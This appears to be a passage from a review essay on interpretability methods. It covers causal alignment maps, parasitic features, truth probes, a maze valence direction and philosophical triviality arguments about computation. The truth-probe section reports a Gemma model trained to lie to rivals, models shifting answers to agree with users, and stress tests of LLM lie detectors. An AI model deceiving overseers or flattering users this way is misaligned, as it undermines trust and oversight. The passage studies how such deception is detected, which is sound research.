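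Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can match the network to the combined algorithm under three assumptions:

1. **Steerability.** A steering direction exists for the output.
2. **Discrimination.** A discriminative direction exists for the input property.
3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not the same line, and the inputs in each class are close enough together along the discriminative direction, compared with how far normal states are from the steering thresholds.

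The proof relies on an invertible linear map being able to read along one direction and write along another, with any scaling. The scaling must be large enough for a difference in gender to push the state past the verb's threshold, but small enough that ordinary differences among masculine subjects don't. Suppose gender is always beyond ±1, number is ±0.5, and the verb's thresholds are ±0.25. A gender difference of 2 then has to move number by more than 0.75, so the scaling must exceed 0.375. Differences within a gender must move number by less than 0.25, which is possible if they are smaller than about 0.67.

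A rotation has to read and write along the same line and can't rescale anything. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions, which require the two classes to be further apart along the discriminative direction. This is roughly the situation in the thought experiment, where a rotation was enough.

The theorem seems to need one more assumption, that the network gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, which agrees with the algorithm only if the original output did. The assumption fails in the last row of the table. The theorem is therefore sound for swaps between classes, or for tasks the network can do. Sutter and colleagues' experiment on gender and verbs doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because they trained the map to leave the output unchanged when the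 genders matched.

### Two experiments

Both experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps only the first coordinate.

For the verb task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map in Pythia-1b on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested it on 50 others. Swapping gender strongly affected the number of the verb in many layers. Plain rotations had a weaker but still noticeable effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer had a log odds ratio of 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well as the flexible map (2.53 against 2.46), making the intended verb forms about 13 times more likely relative to the others. The standard version of DAS, which uses a rotation, can therefore find false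 matches too.

Nobody would propose that gender controls the number of English verbs, so this false match is harmless. The other task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, get 11, and carry 1 to the tens. If we replace this carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but earlier attempts to find its carry variable with rotations had failed.

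The more flexible map found a direction in layer 20 that controlled the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, and a researcher could easily have reported this as the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues then trained the map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number. Llama would get sums wrong if it added 7 for a carry, so success with 10 is hardly evidence that it uses this direction to carry.

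Another false match involved sentiment. In sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding", swapping the model's internal information about whether the noun was about food or entertainment could control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. The swap made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

### Telling parasitic from faithful features

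Sutter and colleagues plotted the map's two special coordinates to see what the map had done. They moved randomly chosen test prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed.

For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts lie in the region of the plot where the model writes singular verbs, and plural prompts lie where it writes plural verbs, as expected. In the two parasitic cases, the prompts form two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lie where the output doesn't change. The regions where the output does change are separated along the other diagonal, away from the normal prompts.

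In the thought experiment, if we copy both gender and number from "The woman" to "The man", the state becomes (+1, −0.5), the usual state for "The woman", and the model still writes "is". The verb changes only if we copy the mixture of the two and nothing else. Swapping GPT-2's whole MLP had no useful effect for a similar reason.

For addition, they also deleted both coordinates at layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent (standard deviation 0.13) after deleting random planes. So the model hardly relies on this plane to add, though Sutter and colleagues say this isn't conclusive, because later components may have compensated. They couldn't run this test on the verb task, because gender never determines the model's choice of verb.

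The definition is harder to apply than it looks from the plots, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent. Sutter and colleagues think two directions are independent if they concern unrelated properties of the training data, or if moving along one doesn't affect the threshold on the other. Neither condition is necessary, so a feature that fails both may still be parasitic. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but carrying a one and adding ten clearly don't, so the diagnosis in that case has to rest on the plot, the deletion and the success with other numbers. Together these are good evidence against this particular direction, but Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

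### States that the network never visits

After a swap, the network may be in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that some swap of this kind produces a state outside the normal ones unless the normal states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured the problem for DAS, SAE reconstructions and adding a difference of class means. In all three cases, the altered states differed from normal states more than normal states differed from each other.

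This can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, it doesn't matter whether a swap gives it an unusual size. But an unusual state can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).$$

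The network answers "A" if any unit is positive. The class A states $(a, b, c, d)$ are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. The class B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", but only because $u_3$ is active. No normal input activates $u_3$, so the intervention's success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

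Such a change can also stay hidden in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives "A" in those contexts, but in others it gives a third answer that the normal states would not give there.

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered state toward the average of normal states with the intended values. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. In artificial data, directions trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller deviations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

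Allowing only swaps that produce normal states wouldn't rule out parasite features either. Sutter and colleagues point out that a swap may put the network in a state that it normally reaches for other inputs. In the thought experiment, the man's state became (0, +0.5). If the gender neuron is 0 for subjects without a gender, this is also the state for "The children next to the counter", where "are" is the right verb.

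## Separating rival interpretations of one direction

A direction that passes every test so far could still represent any of several properties that are correlated in the test sentences. This problem arose early in research on "truth directions", because true statements also tend to be more familiar, more probable and more acceptable to say than false ones.

### A consistency condition that everything satisfies

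Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to find a language model's knowledge without labelled examples, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero if either probability is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50–50 every time. Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

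Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the question satisfies the conditions of contrast-consistent search. For example, a function could assign $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse to all others. The two values always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express such a property or that training would find it.

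Researchers gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with them. The simpler methods picked out the random word instead, as did many CCS runs, some perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

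Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contains both Alice's word and the candidate answer, so the probes might only detect whether the two words match.

Training on labelled examples doesn't remove the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on true and false statements from several subjects. In the last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probes classified 83 per cent of new scientific statements correctly, but only 41 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53 per cent. CCS did no better. In the same layer, its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with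 one, so it was mostly detecting negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann also list contents that would fit ordinary training data about as well as truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". Requiring more logical consistency wouldn't exclude these, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, is also 1.

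### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Later work partly explains the failures on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failures depend more on the language model than on the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the layer also matters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine of LLaMA's 60 layers.

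Probes also transfer unevenly between kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most probes don't transfer to a new task, except among tasks that require factual recall. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But the same probes were close to chance (about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt asked for false statements.

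A probe trained on all these cases together did work on all of them, so failed transfer is poor evidence that no general truth direction exists. However, when Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along a general direction, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly, while steering along most of the single-domain directions strengthened that preference slightly. The general direction may be useful for detecting truth without being what the model uses to answer.

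*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) provides a case where two contents coincide exactly. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained there are the same probe. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

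Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials then scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together recovered the true bit perfectly from the same layer, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Its success therefore shows that the layer still contained the bit, but not that the model believed anything about it.

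More validation on ally trials wouldn't have helped. In another part of the study, two probes for one Llama-3.1-8B prompt both scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Newer studies therefore build test sets in which truth and its rivals disagree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) looks at cases where an answer's correctness conflicts with the model's own judgement of it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three such sets:

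- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]".

Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with the instructions, passed all three. This is progress, but the training data was designed to rule out one of the three rival interpretations, and a probe that detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" would probably pass these tests too.

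### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with questionnaires, because a test of intelligence may partly measure reading speed. They call the property being measured the construct. A measure has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports one interpretation of it over plausible rivals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, apply this idea to directions and look for four kinds of evidence. For a direction labelled "the subject is plural", they would be roughly these:

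- **Convergent validity:** different signs of the same content give the same reading. The projection is high for "keys" and also for "children", which has no final "s".
- **Discriminant validity:** properties that the label treats as irrelevant make no difference. "News" reads as singular, and plurals for people and objects read alike.
- **Nomological validity:** the reading relates to other quantities as the content should. It appears once the subject is known, and it predicts the verb.
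- **Causal validity:** the model's normal choice of verb depends on the direction, beyond being open to steering along it.

The first step is to name the rival interpretations and find inputs for which they make different predictions. For example, "the main subject is plural" and "a plural verb comes next" both fit "The keys", but only the first fits "The keys that the man", because the next verb there should be singular.

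A researcher has to make the prediction before taking the measurement. Otherwise, after seeing a high reading for "news", they can change the label to "plural or looks plural", and no result would ever count against it. This is the disjunction problem again. To make the prediction useful, the researcher also has to specify how large a difference would matter.

### A good-bad direction in a maze

Li and colleagues tested whether a direction represents valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Han and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning in mazes gives a model reward-related directions that affect its behaviour elsewhere, and had called them a "functional welfare axis". The label matters because people might use such a direction to monitor the model's welfare if it measured valence.

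A language model makes 15 moves in a text maze. Under the rules in the prompt, one kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At some point, a wind carries the player onto one of these tiles, whatever the model does. In the announced version, the model is told three steps in advance which kind of tile it will be. The unannounced version has the same maze and wind but no announcement.

After the wind, both twins can get a "receipt" for the points, either numeric (+15 or −15) or verbal (the wind added or subtracted fifteen points). All the models could correctly report whether their score had gone up or down. The twins therefore have the same explicit information about the outcome but differ in how they got it. If the direction represents the valence of the outcome, its reading should be the same for both twins and both receipts.

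The direction was the difference between the average activations after good and bad outcomes. To measure transfer, Li and colleagues divided the amount by which the direction's AUROC exceeded 0.5 in the new condition by the same amount in the original condition. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on numeric receipts scored 0.670 on numeric receipts and 0.648 on verbal ones, so it kept 0.148/0.170, or 87 per cent, of its advantage over chance. These are the shares kept in four models.

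| Model | Numeric to verbal receipt (%) | Verbal to numeric receipt (%) | Announced to unannounced, numeric receipt (%) | Announced to unannounced, verbal receipt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87 | 69 | 24 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 88 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 161 | 37 | 34 | 68 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 97 | 83 | 55 | 71 |

The convergent evidence is fairly good from numbers to words, where all four models kept at least 87 per cent. Gemma's 161 per cent is mostly due to a poor starting point, since its direction scored only 0.579 on the numeric receipts. The evidence is weaker from words to numbers.

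The discriminant evidence is much worse for the valence label. With the same numeric receipt, a direction fitted on announced histories kept only 24 to 55 per cent of its advantage on unannounced ones. In three of the models, part of that loss arises because outcomes are harder to read in unannounced histories with any direction. It is fairer to compare the announced direction with one fitted on unannounced histories. The announced direction has about half the advantage of the unannounced one in the Qwen models and GPT-oss, and does as well in Gemma. The valence label predicts no difference, so it still fails in most of the models, but by a smaller margin than in the first comparison.

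Another experiment used edited transcripts. Swapping the good and bad announcements, with everything else unchanged, removed 109 per cent of the gap between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind, so the gap slightly reversed. Swapping the sentences that reported where the player had landed removed only 18 per cent. The comparison is uneven, because those sentences gave only coordinates and the announcement was the only sentence that named the outcome outright.

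The nomological evidence is mixed. As an announced event approached, the gap between good and bad readings grew in three of the four models, as one would expect if a nearer reward is worth more, but it shrank in Gemma. Li and colleagues also tested whether the direction helped predict the points still to come. They decided beforehand that it should contribute at least 10 per cent of the explained variance, but it never contributed more than 4 per cent in these four models.

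### Steering, removal and further training

Steering along the direction and removing it gave different results. In Qwen3-4B, a push along the direction, about as large as the shift that a bad announcement causes, changed 3.8 per cent of moves. Pushes of the same length along eight random directions each changed at most 1 per cent. So the direction has a specific effect on behaviour. But the announcements themselves changed many more moves, about 41 per cent for bad ones and 24 per cent for good ones.

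Removing the direction barely changed that larger effect. Twins with good and bad announcements made different moves 31.3 per cent of the time before removal and 30.3 per cent after. The model could apparently respond to the announcement without this direction, at least at the layer tested. Since the edit covered only the position where the model chose its move, the model could also have recovered the announcement from earlier positions. Gemma's moves depended somewhat more on its direction, and removing it lowered the rate from about 51 to 45 per cent.

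Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes by reinforcement learning, using Han and colleagues' settings, and repeated the tests.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of explained variance in future points | 3.3 | 37.6 |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8 | 19.3 |
| Advantage kept from announced to unannounced histories | 24 | 40 |
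| Gap removed by swapping announcements | 109 | 70 |
| Moves changed by steering | 3.8 | 1.0 |

After training, the direction was much more closely related to value, and the model's behaviour depended on it more. But steering had less effect, probably because the model had become more consistent in its choices. The history still mattered, although on the fairer comparison the announced direction now had about 80 per cent of the advantage of one fitted on unannounced histories, up from 47 per cent. A second training run with a different batch size and schedule produced smaller changes, including a share of only 8.8 per cent for future points, so the size of the improvement seems to depend on the details of training.

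The direction can still be labelled "related to the outcome and its value", but not "the valence of the outcome, however the model learned of it". The claim that one can influence behaviour through the direction also still holds. A welfare monitor that used this direction could give different readings for the same event in two models because only one had been warned.

That doesn't rule out valence altogether. On some theories, how good an outcome is depends on what one expected or how one interprets it, so history should matter. But these theories also need to predict how it matters. If valence were just the difference between the actual and expected reward, a fully announced outcome should produce little response when it arrives. In three of the four models, announced outcomes were easier to read afterwards than unannounced ones, which seems to be the opposite of this prediction.

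### Rivals that nobody has named

Because the researchers had built the maze, they could identify one hidden rival interpretation. Without receipts, the distances to the two tiles predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.949, so a direction that tracked position could have looked like one that tracked reward. In the receipt experiments, they so made the same landing place good in one version and bad in another. Ordinary text varies in too many respects for researchers to balance it this way.

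One can instead train a classifier on everything the label treats as irrelevant, as *Excess Separability* does when looking for traces of training data. Its control combines averaged word vectors, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and probabilities from a different language model. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that separates older from newer Wikipedia text, this control was right about 86 per cent of the time without using anything the tested model had computed from the text. High probe accuracy on WikiMIA therefore can't show that the model remembers anything. On matched samples from the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, the control was near chance.

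Subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's doesn't solve the problem, because adding features to the control can make it less accurate. In simulations where the model retained no information, increasing the control from 96 to 1,200 features lowered its accuracy from 65 to 57 per cent, because it had more to learn from the same number of examples. A test based on the largest difference between probe and control across the layers then had a false-positive rate of 99 per cent, up from 3 per cent.

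It is better to find inputs that the control can't separate. *Excess Separability* used models whose developers had added a random half of a benchmark to the training data, which leaves no systematic difference in wording between the halves. The control separated the halves with about 51 per cent accuracy. One of four tests of the models' activations seemed to find a sign of memory, with a p-value of 0.0075. The p-value rose to 0.0745 when the calculation included the uncertainty in the test's correction for surface differences.

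## Constraints that rule out trivial attributions

Researchers can test a label only against the rival labels they think of, so it would be better to have a constraint that rules out whole classes of bad attributions at once. Philosophers have looked for one since Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of computation, any physical object computes anything.

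*Computation in Context* (2024) describes a loose account of implementation called the simple mapping account. Under this account, a system implements a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the transitions between the physical states match those between the computation's states.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction:

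1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute stages.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from some natural clock always reaches it. Its states in the first minute, $s_1$, therefore don't overlap with its states in the second, $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$.
3. Choose a machine, such as one that alternates between two states. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
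4. Define the physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$", and $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$".
5. Pair $a$ with A and $b$ with B. The rock goes through $abababa$, so it implements the machine.

The same steps work for any other machine that takes no input. They use "or" to join whatever happened to occur, as in the label "plural or looks plural".

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle says that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks the deeper problem is that an object is a computer only if someone treats its states as symbols, whereas it is a carburettor because of its physical effects. He accepts that a stricter definition requiring causal relations between program states could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks that whether something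 computes would still depend on an observer.

If Searle is right, "this part of the network computes the subject's number" is partly a fact about the researcher.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of the machine. A real implementation must go from $a$ to $b$ however it got into $a$, but the rock might have done something else if the weather at 12:03 had been slightly different. If the machine also has a rule that leads from C to D, the rock needs states that would follow this rule, even if the machine never enters C during the run.

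These conditions are easy to meet. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every machine that takes no inputs. The clock reliably moves through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We pair the clock's sequence at the first dial setting with one run of the machine, then use other settings for the states that this run missed.

A system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs also implements any machine that takes inputs, as long as the system's outputs match the machine's. A device with these parts that always outputs 0 would implement a program that checks whether each number it receives is prime and outputs 0 either way.

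Chalmers solves this by dividing the machine's state into components, each with its own region of the physical system. Every combination of component values must then lead to the right next combination. If there are three components, it isn't enough for each to keep its own record of the inputs, because the next value of one component usually depends on the other two, which its record leaves out. Each component could record all three, but then the records would triple in length at every step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long after 100 steps.

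Therefore, no realistic object could implement a complex machine of this kind by accident. Chalmers admits that an impossibly large object could. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) argues that theories meant to avoid universal implementation are still consistent with a weaker result.

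Some philosophers object to relying on counterfactuals at all. Tim Maudlin asked how blocking a connection that a system isn't using could change its conscious experience, and Bishop replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. This may be a good objection to some theories of consciousness, but it matters less for interpretability, because a claim like "this direction controls the verb" is already about what would happen if the direction had a different value.

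### How the problem came back

A language model has most of what Chalmers's easy cases needed. Its activation vectors serve as a record of the input, and a good model also gives the right outputs. That leaves only the requirement of separate components to prevent trivial matches.

Interpretability researchers weakened that requirement when they moved from neurons to directions. With an unrestricted alignment map, a component can be any coordinate of the layer under any invertible transformation. The records don't have to grow either, because an activation is in theory a real number with unlimited digits, which can store a whole text. This seems to be why Sutter and colleagues could prove that unrestricted maps match a network to every algorithm that solves its task. Their matches also satisfy the counterfactuals, since the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after every swap.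 Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument and think it plausibly applies to all the earlier causal accounts of implementation.

### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Neuroscientists often do this when they compare brain recordings with a computer model, because the next group of neurons could probably read out anything a linear map can. Some think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, and others think they are unnecessarily restrictive.

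The argument from easy reading is reasonable, but it only supports using a linear map to read activations. An interchange intervention also writes to them, so requiring the map to be linear does not rule out parasite features.

Another option is to limit the map's complexity. The shapes-and-faces task has 16 possible inputs, and the lookup-table map from the proof gives each layer state a code with three coordinates, which allows $16^3 = 4{,}096$ codes. Only 16 of these occur without a swap. The map has to supply states for the other 4,080 to support a three-step algorithm, so the map arguably does the computing. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, similarly argues that the triviality arguments fail on grounds of computational complexity.

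A limit on the map's complexity would exclude the lookup table. But Sutter and colleagues' learned maps were ordinary reversible networks, and the maps matched other networks to algorithms that those networks had not learned. There is also still no principled way to choose the limit.

### Naturalness and prior content

David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. For example, "green" is more natural than "green if seen before 2030, otherwise blue" because the things it groups resemble each other. If only natural states can implement a computation, then "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" can't implement one. Geiger and colleagues mention this constraint, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith. Chalmers doesn't use it, because there seems to be no objective way to separate natural from unnatural states for this purpose.

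One of Geiger and colleagues' circuits for the shapes-and-faces task computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four inputs. To make the circuit act as if $B_1$ ("the shapes are the same") were fixed at 1, we have to set $D_1$ to 1 and rewire $D_2$ so that it compares only the faces. The vehicle for "the shapes are the same" is then an operation on the circuit rather than a set of its states, and few people would call such a vehicle natural.

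Labels for directions are harder to judge. "Plural" seems more natural to us than "plural or looks plural", but "ends in s" might be more natural than either for a model that learned English from pieces of words.

Other philosophers, including Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla, connect computation to content. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". On this view, the rock implements nothing interesting because its states don't represent anything. If we already know what a system's states represent, we can reject any algorithm that gives them different contents.

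The contents of a network's parts can be used to choose which algorithm it implements only if those contents come from somewhere other than the algorithm. Interpretability researchers often match a network to an algorithm to find out what its parts represent, so they can't also use the contents to choose the algorithm. They could instead assign contents using a theory based on information or learning, but those theories disagree about what the direction that responds to "news" represents.

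### Permissive about implementation, strict about explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive result that a network implements an algorithm if any invertible map, however strange, makes the two match. They take an interventionist view of explanation, on which we explain something by saying what would change it. Even a strange map fully meets this standard, because for every "what if" question about the algorithm, it specifies a change to the network that gives the same answer, and it lets us change one variable without disturbing the others.

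They say that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation. If we wanted to understand only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time, it would be hard to ask for more than a true claim. But we usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, and no benchmark covers everything people mean by "summarise this text".

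Geiger and colleagues return to the child who compares shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. A child who fails may still have a state that corresponds to $B_2$, but at best that state represents sameness only within some limited domain.

An algorithm can predict something about arrows only if the network turns arrows into the right values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the map picks out vehicles unrelated to how the network works. This partly justifies using linear maps where they find variables that keep working on new inputs. The right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks.

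They also have a reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well. People look for short, general descriptions of a task, and a system that has to learn the task from limited examples may also do better with a short, general solution.

This seems the most useful of the proposals, because it turns a dispute about which maps are legitimate into something researchers can measure. But prediction doesn't always show which map is right. The two formulas that Sutter and colleagues built into networks give the same output for every possible input, and reversible maps fitted both even on freshly drawn inputs. The test needs inputs of a new kind, like the arrows, and the wrong map may still predict those correctly.

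### Evidence from predicting errors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a known mechanism helps predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct will make a mistake. They used linear subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) had found on ordinary prompts.

In the indirect-object task, the algorithm's variable records the order of the names. To predict whether the model would answer a new sentence correctly, Huang and colleagues used a method they call counterfactual simulation. They copied the variable's value from that sentence into several others that the model was known to get right. If the model had computed the variable properly, the swaps should produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The more often they did, the more likely the model was to answer the new sentence correctly.

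They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the task, such as writing prices in a different currency. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last prompt token. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, for one change to each of the five tasks.

| Task and change | Confidence (best setting) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
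|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten prompt changes tested, and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary prompts, where the probe did better on price ranges (0.955 against 0.907) and instruction following (0.940 against 0.919). Both methods used information that correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts, but the causal variables were more likely to stay informative when the prompts changed.

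The method requires knowing where the answer is in the output. On prices in a different currency, the score fell from 0.856 to 0.624 when the researchers compared the first few words of the output instead of the answer itself. The method also had no advantage over confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and probably don't share one mechanism.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) and prediction usually improved together, but some representations in early layers had high IIA and were still poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it does. Huang and colleagues suggest that, of two representations with similar IIA, we might prefer the one that predicts better, which applies Geiger and colleagues' criterion.

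The results support the idea that causal variables generalise better than mere correlates. They don't show that we can use prediction to choose between rival algorithms, because the researchers took one algorithm for each task from earlier work and didn't test others against it. The researchers also used only linear subspaces, so the experiment doesn't compare restricted maps with unrestricted ones.

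### Learning history

Geiger and colleagues add that we need to know how a system learns to predict what further training will do to it. There is suggestive evidence that some networks first memorise answers, then gradually replace them with a general algorithm at about the time they begin to do well on new inputs. An explanation that fits both stages equally well would not capture this change.

Requiring that training produced the mechanism would also exclude matches found in networks with random weights. It wouldn't exclude a wrong content that training rewarded just as much as the right one, such as "a plural verb comes next".

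| Constraint | What it excludes | What still passes | Reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and counterfactual structure | Rocks and walls that match a single run | Any algorithm for the task, if the map is flexible enough | Claims about mechanisms are partly about what would happen otherwise |
| Linear maps only | Lookup tables | Parasite features | Later layers can easily read linear information |
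| Limit on map complexity | Maps that do most of the computing | Fairly simple maps to the wrong algorithm | The network should do the work |
| Naturalness | States joined by an arbitrary "or" | Natural labels that are wrong | Some groupings reflect real similarities |
| Independent theory of content | Algorithms that conflict with known contents | Whatever the chosen theory leaves open | Computation may require states that already have content |
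| Generalisation | Matches that hold only on familiar inputs | Rivals that agree on the new inputs too | Explanations should predict |
| Learning history | Matches in untrained networks | Contents that training rewarded equally | Training explains why the mechanism exists |

### When several explanations fit

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits it better than any other candidate. That depends on what we can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature.

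*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which we can adapt to verbs. A network has two internal nodes, A and B. Both are 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the network outputs "are" if either node is 1. We want to know which nodes make up the circuit for agreement. To test a candidate circuit, we set every node outside it to 0 and see whether the verbs are still right.

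| Circuit | Verbs in ordinary sentences | Singular subject, A set to 1 | Singular subject, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | Always "is" | "is" | "is" |
| A | All correct | "are" | "is" |
| B | All correct | "is" | "are" |
| A and B | All correct | "are" | "are" |
| Full network | All correct | "are" | "are" |

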